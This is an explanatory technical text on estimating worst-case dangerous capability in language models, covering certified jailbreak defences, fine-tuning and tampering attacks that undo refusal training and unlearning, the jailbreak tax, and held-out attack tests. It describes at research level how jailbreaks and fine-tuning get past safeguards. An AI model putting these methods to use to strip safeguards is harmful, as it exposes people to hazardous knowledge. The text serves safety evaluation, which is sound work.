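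*p* − (1 − β^*d*)

of the copies of the altered prompt. If *p* is 0.99 and β is 0.9, this is 0.52 for six replacements and 0.47 for seven. The developer has a proof against any six replacements, whatever the new words are and however clever the attacker is, but no proof against seven. The price is that the detector sees only about a tenth of each prompt, and few detectors would still be right 99 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues also prove that nobody can get a stronger guarantee from *p* alone, since some detector with the same *p* would violate it. Going further requires extra assumptions about the detector.

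Chen and colleagues' certificates for real systems cover only small changes to a prompt. On a standard set of harmful requests, they certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 token changes anywhere in the prompt, and one based on Llama-3-8B against an average of 6.41 changes when the attacker could alter only a suffix. Rewriting a request as a story changes far more tokens than that. The certificates also apply to the detector's decision, not to the quality of the language model's output, and Chen and colleagues expect certifying the output to remain difficult in practice.

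Other recent work refines certificates of the same general type. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) obtains tighter guarantees with less computation against small changes such as synonym swaps. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) also measures its guarantee in token edits. SmoothLLM's original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once enough of its characters change, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the milder assumption that it usually fails. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) does certify generated text, but only against attackers who tamper with the training data, not those who write prompts.

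The defence Erase-and-Check deletes tokens one at a time from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If an attacker has added a suffix no longer than the maximum deletion, one of these versions is the original harmful request, so the defence detects the attacked request at least as reliably as the filter detects the plain one. This is a containment argument with a complete search, because the defence tries every suffix length up to the maximum. The argument doesn't cover longer suffixes or other kinds of change to the prompt.

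Pratap and colleagues tried Erase-and-Check on fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play, that have no separate suffix to delete. Attacks succeeded 13.16 percent of the time at each of three deletion depths, compared with 13.33 percent with no defence. Four of the six models had refused every attack without the defence, so it could help only the other two. Even so, the success rate didn't change with depth, as one would expect if the theorem's condition didn't hold. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to these prompts.

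Carlini and colleagues point out that most certificates also apply only to a specific set of examples. If the developer certified a detector on all 100 pathogen questions, the certificate would not cover a 101st question that an attacker thought of, even if the attacker changed none of its tokens.

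## Running the stronger method hard enough without distorting the result

Nobody can prove that a language model's answers after fine-tuning are the best it can give, so the developer's upper bound depends on how well its testers ran the fine-tuning. If the run is too weak to bring out what the model knows, or damages that knowledge, the score will be too low and the developer might release a dangerous model. The run may also teach the model things it didn't know before, which makes the score too high and might lead the developer to hold back a safe model.

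More training can fix a weak run, but it can also damage the model or teach it new facts. Testers therefore need a separate check for each problem before reporting the result.

### Finding out whether the run is too weak

Carlini and colleagues list checks for attacks on image classifiers, and most of them have a counterpart in fine-tuning. The simplest is to double the number of steps, say from 100 to 200, and see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, testers should keep adding steps until the success rate levels off. Gradient-based attacks usually level off within 1,000 steps on standard photo datasets, but researchers have sometimes needed a million. Carlini and colleagues add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so testers have little reason to stop early.

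Another check is to plot the attack's success rate against the size of the change the attacker may make. The success rate should never fall as the limit is raised. With no limit it should reach 100 percent, because the attacker could replace the picture with one of something else. If it doesn't, the testers have made a mistake in running the attack. For fine-tuning, the closest equivalent to removing the limit is training a copy of the model on the test questions and their answers. That copy's score is useless as a bound, but if it is far below 100 percent, something is wrong with the training code or the scoring.

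For fine-tuning, the curve should show the best score of any version saved so far. A plateau shows only that one kind of effort has stopped helping. *TamperBench* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 64 harmful examples, trying 70 settings. The best settings reached about 0.63 on StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model complies and gives a specific, convincing answer. Allowing other optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights) brought no improvement, so the search seemed complete. With 3,000 examples, however, the best score rose to about 0.7.

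Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect that some useless defences would pass every item, and some of the best defences known in 2019 did not. They add that running a well-known attack with its default settings isn't enough, because researchers chose those settings to beat older defences.

### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

Most of these checks look for symptoms of a weak attack. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose testing the attack more directly by putting a weakness into the system and seeing whether the attack finds it.

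Their test uses the structure of an image classifier, whose last layer turns the features computed by the earlier layers into a label. The testers take one image and make many altered copies, some well within the attacker's budget and others using all of it. They keep the earlier layers of the defended classifier and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. If the new layer can't separate them perfectly, the testers skip the image.

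The new last layer groups the original image with the slightly altered copies and gives a different label to every copy that uses the full budget. Each full-budget copy is therefore a successful attack by construction. The testers then run their usual attack on this modified classifier. If it finds no image that changes the label, it is too weak, because such images are certain to exist.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences. To pass, an attack had to find the planted weakness in at least 95 percent of images. Eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, which confirmed that the original attacks had been too weak, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. For one of these, the original attack had found the planted weakness only 4 percent of the time, because a coding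 error let part of the classifier change during the attack. With the error fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found the weakness every time, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60 percent to 1 percent or less. The other defence included a detector for altered images, which the original attack had ignored. An attack that also targeted the detector cut the defence's accuracy from 99 percent to below 12 percent.

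Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One misapplied a sound attack by steering each image away from the classifier's label instead of the correct one. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test couldn't reveal this mistake because the modified classifier always starts with the right label. In the other, the planted weakness was too easy to find; random guessing found it more than 75 percent of the time.

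To avoid making the test too easy, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. Testers then compare the attack with random guessing on that version. If guessing does about as well, passing the test means little. The test can also be too hard, since four of the improved attacks that broke the defences they targeted still failed it, though in some of those cases a better attack probably exists.

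The developer could do something similar with a language model by training a copy to refuse harmless chemistry questions that the model used to answer, then trying its fine-tuning procedure on that copy. If the procedure brings back only half of the answers, the score of 31 on the pathogen questions is probably too low as well. A full recovery would be encouraging, but the model's original refusal training might be harder to undo.

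### How much the settings matter

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) show in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that some of the many small choices in fine-tuning can reverse a conclusion. They re-examined two defences meant to survive fine-tuning. RepNoise pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and adjusts the model to withstand them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and called it the first method to hold up under the rigorous attacks in the paper's evaluation.

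Qi and colleagues first changed only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples. TAR had lowered a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology to 25 percent, the level of guessing. In the original evaluation, two fine-tuning attacks failed completely and a third raised accuracy to about 45 percent. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of every attack exceeded 60 percent, close to the accuracy before TAR. The original figures fell within the range of the five runs, so they were accurate, but they came from single runs that failed to recover most of the knowledge. RepNoise also failed in some repeated runs. Its original evaluation had used the same order of examples every time, so it could not show whether the result depended on that order.

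Repeating the run is a cheap remedy. Suppose each run has a 30 percent chance of recovering the hidden knowledge. One run misses it 70 percent of the time, while the chance that ten runs all miss it is

0.7^10 ≈ 0.03.

Both defences also did worse when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training code with a widely used library. They traced some of the failed attacks on TAR to very large gradients in the first few training steps, which probably wrecked the model before it could recover anything. Starting the training more gently removed the problem, and the attack then worked consistently. As with the obfuscated gradients that protected image classifiers, the defence had obstructed the search but left the knowledge in place. Testers who see the training error jump in the first few steps should suspect that their run has failed for the same reason.

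In one case, Qi and colleagues raised a model's score without fine-tuning. An early version of TAR scored 25 percent when the testers presented each question in the standard test format and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its whole reply, accuracy rose above 45 percent. TAR's developers later released a version without this weakness, but it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

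Averaging across runs can also hide a successful attack. TAR's main result was an average over 28 attacks, most of them variations on the same kind of fine-tuning. Only two attacks used LoRA, and they succeeded. If two attacks reach 60 percent accuracy and the other 26 stay at 25 percent, the average is 27.5 percent, which looks like a near-perfect defence. A real attacker would use one of the two that worked, so a bound should come from the highest score.

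*TamperBench* automates much of this search. It tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks. For nearly every pairing of model and attack, a program ran 40 trials, using the results so far to choose the next settings. On every model, including five with added defences, at least one attack reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while leaving most of the model's general ability intact.

The most effective kind of attack trained the model on harmful requests that contained a jailbreak prompt. It had the highest score on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning and 0.81 for the LoRA version. These gaps are small, but a tester who used only this attack would have underestimated the worst case on the other seven models.

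The ninth attack changed the prompt's embeddings rather than the model's weights. It was comparatively mild on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. But each run took seven or eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run, so the team used one published setting and did not search for a better one. It is therefore unclear from this result whether such attacks are weaker or were just tuned less.

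Even a thorough search through fine-tuning settings may miss a different type of attack. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that two attacks that need few resources raised success rates against defences of this kind from under 10 percent to between 16 and 97 percent.

### When training damages the model

A search that optimizes only for compliance can produce a model that complies but has little capability left. When *TamperBench* chose settings solely for the highest StrongREJECT score, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59 to 18 percent. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question, so guessing gets 10 percent. StrongREJECT rewards specific and convincing answers but doesn't check whether they are correct, so the damaged model could score highly with answers of little use to an attacker.

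The team's main results exclude any trial in which MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by more than 10 percent of its original value. For Qwen3-8B, the lowest acceptable accuracy was therefore about 53 percent. The rule is reasonable, but the team applied it only after the search. The program chose its 40 trials to maximise harmfulness alone, so many of them may have used settings that the rule later excluded. A search that also aimed to preserve accuracy might find a stronger attack within the limit.

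A general test may also miss damage to the model's ability in the subject being evaluated. In 28 cases where MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at least 10 percent, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions usually fell by at least as much. But scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, did not correlate with MMLU-Pro scores. The developer should therefore also test its copy on harmless biology questions close to the dangerous ones.

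Some apparent damage is only a formatting problem. One model defended with TAR scored 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, partly because 22 percent of its replies lacked the answer letter the test asked for. An AI judge that read the full replies put the model's accuracy at 24 percent. Other defended versions of the same model scored at least 40 percent, so most of the loss was real.

Prompts can reduce a model's ability too. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much ability models lose when a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round their refusals, makes them answer. Bomb instructions are hard to grade, so the researchers used instructions or extra training to make models refuse harmless questions with known answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead reworded school mathematics problems to mention dangerous things, which triggered the model's own refusals. They compared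 these with versions of the same problems about things like unicorns, to check that the strange wording wasn't causing the errors.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy.

The second accuracy covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answers, so refusals don't affect it. Llama 3.1 70B originally got 93.9 percent of school mathematics problems right. One jailbreak, which uses another model to rewrite the request repeatedly, had a tax of 91 percent, leaving an accuracy of about 8 percent. Fine-tuning had little or no tax. The same was true of many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of the model complying.

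Among the jailbreaks that Nikolić and colleagues tested, how often a jailbreak got the model to answer did not predict how much it reduced the model's accuracy (the "jailbreak tax"). The jailbreak that meets the fewest refusals therefore may not get the most correct answers.

This seems to support using fine-tuning as a bound, since many prompts reduce the model's ability and careful fine-tuning need not. But the argument is getting weaker. Nikolić and colleagues found that this loss, the "jailbreak tax", was no smaller on larger Llama models, whereas *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that it shrank as models improved. That study tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the five, lost very little under nearly all of them when it could think for as long as possible, though losses were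 larger on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. Most of the 28 jailbreaks would not get past the filters on current products, but the paper notes that the strongest known attack gets past them with almost no tax. It concludes that developers shouldn't count on the tax in a safety case.

If a prompt can leave a model's ability intact, even modest damage from fine-tuning might be enough to break the bound. The developer can measure that damage with the same formula. Suppose the original model answers 80 of 100 harmless biology questions correctly and the fine-tuned copy answers 72. The tax is 10 percent. If the dangerous knowledge suffered equally, an undamaged copy would have given about

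31 / 0.9 ≈ 34

useful answers on the pathogen test. Nobody knows whether the loss was equal, so this is only a rough guide to how much safety margin the damage uses up.

### Recovered knowledge and new knowledge

Suppose the testers now train another copy on 2,000 textbook questions about pathogens, with answers, and that copy gives useful answers to 54 of the 100 test questions. To produce the extra useful answers, the training either brought out information already in the model or added it from the textbook.

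In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) distinguish knowledge the model already had from knowledge that retraining taught it by using facts that don't help anyone guess one another. For example, learning that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated event. They apply an unlearning method to a set of these facts, retrain the model on some of them and test it on the rest. The retraining data doesn't contain the test answers, so a model that gets them right must already have known them.

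Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. They tried three unlearning methods on historical dates, general exam questions and questions about hazardous subjects, and calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining.

Retraining both models is a useful precaution because practice with the question format might raise any model's score, and dividing by the retrained original's score allows for this. As long as the unlearning hadn't badly damaged the model's other knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every unlearning method on all three kinds of fact, so the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

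Guessing contributes to the recovery rate, so the rate doesn't directly measure surviving knowledge. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing gets about 25 percent right. If the retrained original gets 80 percent, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of about 31 percent, which is too low to explain a rate of 88 percent.

The test works only if the facts are independent. To check one set, Deeb and Roger invented names with random birth years. They took a model that had never seen these birthdays, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Its best accuracy was 31.2 percent, close enough to the 25 percent expected from guessing that the difference could be luck, since this was the highest of several results. They could not guarantee independence as firmly for the real facts. They filtered overlapping items out of the hazardous questions, but some overlap may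 remain.

They also used the birthdays to plant a weakness, much as Zimmermann and colleagues did with images. They taught the model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98 percent accuracy. Then they trained only the second half to suppress some of the birthdays, which left the knowledge in the first half intact. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83 percent. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can recover knowledge even when a model selectively hides individual facts, though the hiding was artificial.

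Birthdays gave a different result in the main experiment. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 percent. Facts added after a model's original training may be easier to erase than facts learned during it. A test on such facts could therefore make an unlearning method look better than it is.

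Qi and colleagues use similar reasoning with data that shouldn't contain the missing information. After training on only 100 harmless examples, a model defended with RepNoise largely resumed answering harmful questions. A model defended with TAR recovered much of its accuracy on hazardous biology after training on the material that its designers had meant it to retain. The RepNoise result is more convincing because the TAR material included biology texts, which may have been relevant to the test.

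Deeb and Roger's approach has two main limits. If a model hid every fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others, so a low score on the test facts doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The approach also doesn't suit skills, because it's hard to divide the ability to write code, or to work out why an experiment failed, into independent parts.

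The developer's pathogen questions probably mix facts and skills, so it may need a control model. This should be a model of similar general ability that lacks the dangerous knowledge, perhaps because its developer left the relevant texts out of its training data. The testers give it the same fine-tuning. Training can improve even a model that was hiding nothing, and the control's gain is an estimate of that effect. Here are some invented results:

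| Training | Developer's model: useful pathogen answers | Developer's model: harmless biology | Control model: useful pathogen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 80 | 3 |
| Short training to stop refusals | 31 | 72 | 4 |
| Long training to stop refusals | 22 | 58 | 5 |
| Short training plus textbook questions | 54 | 72 | 27 |

The short training raises the developer's model by 27 points and the control by only one, so nearly all of the 31 reflects ability the developer's model already had. The long training does worse because it damaged the model, as the biology score shows. Adding the textbook questions raises both models by 23 points, which suggests the extra answers come from the textbook.

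### What an inflated bound costs

If users can only send text, 54 useful answers may still be a valid upper bound on what they could get. But that is above the developer's limit of 50, so the developer might delay the release or block legitimate biologists from using the model, even though no prompt could get more than 31.

An inflated score also makes models harder to compare. Suppose the developer improves its unlearning and removes half of the dangerous knowledge. If the textbook questions restore most of it, the new model may also score close to 54, and the developer might abandon a method that works.

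Teaching can even make a weak run look strong. A copy could learn 40 answers from the textbook but still fail to give most of the answers the original model had already learned. Its total might exceed what any prompt could get, even though a prompt could bring out answers to questions that the copy failed. If the developer subtracted the 40 to correct for teaching, the remaining figure could be far too low. So the control model is more useful for deciding whether to trust a score than for correcting it.

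Whether taught answers count as an error depends on who might attack. A person who downloads an open-weight model can train it on textbooks too, so 54 is the relevant figure for that release. OpenAI took this view in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), where it trained a model to be as dangerous as possible. Users who can only send text to a hosted model can't retrain it, but they can paste textbook pages into a prompt. For these users, the developer should repeat the test with those pages in the prompt before relying on 31.

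## Testing the claim against attacks held back for the purpose

The developer now has a fine-tuning procedure that it trusts and a score of 31. It still doesn't know whether prompts that played no part in designing the procedure would elicit a higher score. To find out, it can hide some attacks from the people who design the bounding method and run them once the design is final. These held-out attacks stand in for attacks nobody has invented yet.

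One model gives only one comparison, so the test needs many models. On each one, the testers run the bounding method and all the held-out attacks, then compare the bounding score with the highest held-out score. The share of models on which a held-out attack scores higher than the bounding method estimates how often the bound will fail in future. This estimate is reliable only if future models and attacks resemble those in the test.

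### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues ran the main published test of this kind. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They saved eight versions at even intervals during each method's training, which made 64 models, and added a 65th that the designers of TAR had released. They scored each model by its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses.

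Five of the eleven attacks changed only the input. Two used gradients to find effective token strings, one searched for strings to which the model assigned high probability, one used a second language model to write and improve the text, and the researchers wrote one by hand. The other six were tampering attacks. Two altered the model's activations, one deleted the 15 percent of weights that seemed to matter least, and one fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles. The last two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one with LoRA and one by changing all the weights. Each model's bounding score was the higher of the scores from these two.

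Fine-tuning had no advantage in computing power. By the paper's count, each fine-tuning attack ran text forward through the model at most 16 times, compared with 5,120 to 25,600 times for one of the gradient searches. The paper's list of settings does include fine-tuning runs of 25 and 50 steps, but even these use far less computing power than the search.

Some runs used papers on hazardous biology, which could have taught the model new facts. But a single training step on 64 extracts from non-hazardous papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One step on such material can't teach much, so most of that gain probably came from knowledge the model already had.

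On 64 of the 65 models, the better fine-tuning attack matched or beat the best of the five input-space attacks. For each method, the table gives the accuracy in percent of the version that best combined unlearning with intact general ability.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best input-space attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| Random Misdirection (RMU) | 26 | 34 | 57 |
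| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 |
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |

For five of the eight methods, the best input-space attack gained only one or two points, so outperforming it is weak evidence for a bound. The two RMU rows and the ELM row are more informative, because input-space attacks gained 7 to 14 points and tampering still scored 23 to 33 points higher.

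Tampering had its smallest lead on TAR, where it reached only 36 percent. Qi and colleagues got above 60 percent from another TAR model by repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds, so the 36 percent may reflect a weak search rather than missing knowledge. The bound held on the first TAR model mainly because the prompts did even worse.

WMDP-Bio is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained without hazardous biology texts, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. An attack that taught a model to use such clues could therefore raise its score well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Seven of the eight tampering scores on unlearned models are too high to come from choosing the longest answer alone. All of the input-space scores on those models are below 46 percent, so some of the small gains from prompts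 may not reflect knowledge.

### Harder attacks to bound

The team chose the five input-space attacks from published research and its own ideas. The team also tried prompts with many worked examples and prompts in other languages, but dropped them because they consistently failed. A designer who knows the held-out attacks can favour a bounding method that happens to beat them, even without meaning to.

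The UK AI Security Institute provided a stricter test with a proprietary attack. Its staff on the project knew how the attack worked, but the other researchers had no access to it. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models, leaving five exceptions, whereas five known attacks together had produced one. If each of the six exceptions were equally likely to come from either test, the proprietary attack would still produce at least five of them about 11 percent of the time. The difference may be luck, but it is what one would expect if testing against familiar attacks makes a bound look better than it is.

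Che and colleagues also attacked nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to see whether they would comply with harmful requests. Eight had been trained to refuse such requests, and the ninth had been trained to comply with anything. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five input-space attacks on all eight models trained to refuse, but not on the ninth. Fine-tuning had little to undo in that model, as in the original model in the biology test, where input-space attacks also won. If researchers respond to these exceptions by limiting the claim to models with something suppressed, they should test the narrower claim on new models.

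The bound did much worse against Cascade, a proprietary attack from Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems. Models that were more vulnerable to tampering also tended to be more vulnerable to Cascade, but tampering did not generally score higher than Cascade. Cascade works over several turns of a conversation, while the tampering attacks in this experiment had only one, so the result doesn't show how fine-tuning would do with the same number of turns.

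Our developer could exclude multi-turn conversations from its claim, but chatbot users can always send another message. It would be better to let the testers hold equally long conversations with the fine-tuned copy.

### How often the bound might fail

A record of 64 out of 65 sounds close to certainty. To see how much it proves, let *p* be the true rate of exceptions and suppose that the 65 models are independent. The chance of seeing no more than one exception is

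(1 − *p*)^65 + 65*p*(1 − *p*)^64.

This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.071. With 95 percent confidence, the record rules out exception rates above about 7 percent, but not lower rates. The same calculation for five exceptions in 65 gives an upper limit of about 15.5 percent.

But the models are not independent, as Che and colleagues acknowledge. The eight versions from one unlearning method share a base model, a training set and an algorithm, and each version after the first continues the training of the one before. If a method leaves knowledge that prompts can recover more easily than fine-tuning can, several of its versions may well be exceptions at once.

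The most cautious approach counts each unlearning method once and treats it as an exception if any of its versions is one. The main result then becomes one exception in eight, and the limit rises to about 47 percent, so the experiment can't rule out that nearly half of new unlearning methods would produce a model on which prompting does better.

| Comparison | Exceptions | Highest exception rate consistent with the result |
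|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, counting each unlearned model | 1 of 65 | 7% |
| UK AI Security Institute attack, counting each unlearned model | 5 of 65 | 15.5% |
| Known attacks, counting each unlearning method | 1 of 8 | 47% |
| Known attacks, nine models tested for compliance | 1 of 9 | 43% |

For the Institute's attack, the cautious count depends on how many unlearning methods the five exceptions came from. The limit is again 47 percent if all five came from one method, and 89 percent if each came from a different one.

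The truth for the known attacks probably lies between 7 and 47 percent. A common correction divides the number of models by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of models in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. With groups of eight and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 4.5, so 65 models are worth about 14 independent ones. The single exception shrinks too, to about a fifth of an exception. The limit is therefore somewhere between 19 percent, for no exceptions in 14, and 30 percent, for one. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, since a single exception isn't enough to estimate it.

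Saving more versions of the same models is easy but adds little evidence. To show that the exception rate is below 5 percent, testers need 59 independent models with no exceptions, or 93 with one exception. The models should differ both in their base model and in how their developers suppressed the knowledge.

The count also doesn't show how large each exception is. A prompt that beats fine-tuning by three points would use up little of the developer's 19-point margin, while one that beats it by 25 would exceed the margin. Testers should therefore report the size of each exception as well as how many there are.

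These statistics concern average scores. For a per-item claim, testers would have to count exceptions question by question.

### Taking the best of several attacks

The bound should be compared with the highest score that any held-out attack reaches on each model, not the average. The bound itself can also be the highest score from several attacks, provided that the developer runs all of them on its own model. Running several is usually worth the effort, since no single attack in *TamperBench* was strongest on every model.

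Taking the best of several attacks favours the side with more attacks. If five input-space attacks and two fine-tuning attacks were equally effective and differed only by luck, an input-space attack would score highest five times in seven. Fine-tuning won on 64 models in the main experiment despite this disadvantage, which counts in its favour.

Reporting averages also favored fine-tuning. Che and colleagues ran one of the gradient searches in several ways, including by reusing strings found on other models. Unless they specified otherwise, they reported the mean result for each gradient-guided attack. Suppose three versions of an attack raise a model's score by 2, 3 and 19 points. The mean is 8, so fine-tuning that gains 15 points would appear stronger, even though an attacker could gain 19 with the best version. The two gradient searches were the most effective input-space attacks overall,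 so using the best version of each might have produced more cases where an input-space attack beat fine-tuning.

Random variation in a model's answers can also distort the comparison. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) collected ten answers to each jailbreak prompt and scored them from 0 to 1. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both 0 and 1. With only one answer per prompt, the attack that scores highest may do so by chance. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing the best attack on one set of questions and measuring it again on another, with several answers to each question.

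The same precaution applies to choosing the bounding method. If a team tries six tampering attacks on its models and picks the two that best cover the prompts, it should count exceptions on new models, because it has already used the first set to make that choice.

### What the correlations add

Che and colleagues also looked for patterns across attacks. They tabulated how much each attack raised each model's accuracy, with a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each of the 11 attacks. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted combinations of columns that capture most of the differences between rows. If some models were simply weaker than others against every attack, one combination would be enough. Three combinations, or components, captured 89 percent of the variation.

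This suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses, so a few of them can reveal a good deal about the rest. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) found a similar pattern. It mapped models in two dimensions according to their responses, and attack success varied smoothly across the map. The same happened with 100 versions of a single model that differed only in their standing instructions.

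Three components might be enough in the biology experiment for less interesting reasons. If all eight versions from one unlearning method behaved identically, the 64 versions would provide only eight distinct rows, which can differ in at most seven independent ways. The analysis also gave more weight to models with better unlearning, so the Gradient Difference and TAR models had little effect on the result.

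The attacks may also look more alike than they are because the models had unlearned different amounts. Every attack gains little on a version saved early in training, which has little unlearned knowledge to recover, while attacks can gain much more on a later version. Giving extra weight to models with better unlearning reduces this effect but probably doesn't remove it.

Three components captured 96 percent of the variation among the nine models tested for compliance. The small number of models makes this result less impressive, since nine models can differ in at most eight independent ways.

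The pattern is also a poor guide to which attack will bound the others. The five input-space attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with each other. Four tampering attacks also tended to correlate with them: the two that altered activations, the one that deleted weights and the one that fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia. The two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers, which provided the bound, stood apart from all the others on the first component. So the tampering attacks most useful for predicting how well prompts would work were not the ones that scored above the input-space attacks.

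The high correlations between input-space attacks also weaken the held-out test. Five attacks that succeed and fail on the same models provide much less evidence than five unrelated ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody yet has a general understanding of which attack configurations a safety test needs and which are redundant.

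Che and colleagues tested whether tampering results improve forecasts by using linear regression to predict the best input-space result on each model from the results of a few other attacks. They held out all the models from one unlearning method at a time and predicted their results using the rest, much as an evaluator would have to do with a new method. They also left each input-space attack out of the predictors in turn. With four predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the correlation between forecast and result from 0.77 to 0.83. Including tampering attacks did not improve forecasts of the average input-space result.

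Part of that gain may come from having more combinations to choose from. With one of six input-space attacks held out (the Institute's attack was the sixth), there are five ways to choose four predictors from the remaining five. Adding six tampering attacks raises that to 330. The reported figures are for the best combination in each pool, and the best of 330 will tend to look better than the best of five even if the tampering attacks add no predictive value.

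Che and colleagues argue that the test may understate the value of tampering. The two strongest input-space attacks had a correlation of 0.88, so when one was held out, a similar attack remained among the predictors. A new attack might not resemble any of the predictors, and tampering results might then help more. Both objections are reasonable, and we can't tell from the experiment which effect is larger. Either way, a regression forecast estimates the middle of the likely results, so it will often be too low. A developer who wanted an upper bound would have to add a margin to the forecast.

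Forecasts also carried over poorly to a different set of questions. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio had a correlation of 0.64 with scores on the UK AI Security Institute's own biology test. The researchers first used WMDP-Bio accuracy to predict those scores, then checked whether the WMDP-Bio gains from tampering could explain the remaining differences. They found only weak correlations, except for deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia.

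This experiment tested forecasting, not whether fine-tuning still beats prompting on the second test. Even so, the developer should be wary of using a good record on WMDP-Bio to support a claim about its own 100 pathogen questions, and should run the held-out attacks on those questions too.

### Attacks unlike the held-out ones

A small set of held-out attacks can easily miss the one that matters. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B resisted best on average, with a mean success rate of 9 percent, and half of the attacks never succeeded on it. But one attack worked 82 percent of the time and another 51 percent. If a tester had held out five of the 30 at random, the chance of missing both would have been

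(25/30) × (24/29) ≈ 0.69.

A tester who missed the stronger attacks would have compared the bounding method with much weaker ones. Held-out attacks that work in different ways should help more than close variants of one attack.

Held-out attacks may also be weak because nobody has adapted them to the defence. Earlier researchers had reported that a standard gradient search failed against a version of Zephyr-7B treated with RMU. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) adapted the search to unlearning, and it raised the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 30 to 54 percent. In the Llama experiment, the table's best input-space attack on the RMU model reached only 34 percent. The base models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an adapted search might have done better on Llama too.

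Fine-tuning still came out ahead of the adapted search on all three protected versions of Zephyr. These are the results in percent when the fine-tuning used just five hazardous examples:

| Protection | Adapted prompt search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 53.9 | 62.4 |
| NPO, another unlearning method | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| Refusal training | 49.0 | 57.3 |

The 1.4-point lead on the NPO model could be luck, since it is about one standard error for a score on this 1,273-question test. But fine-tuning on 1,000 examples unrelated to the hazardous material fully restored accuracy on all three models, so the close result seems to come from a very short run rather than from a limit of fine-tuning.

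Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to an unforeseen attack in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They made simple changes to the wording of WMDP-Bio questions and tried them on models treated with the same eight unlearning methods. Adding irrelevant text to the question raised an ELM model's accuracy to 57 percent. No other unlearning method showed a comparable gain.

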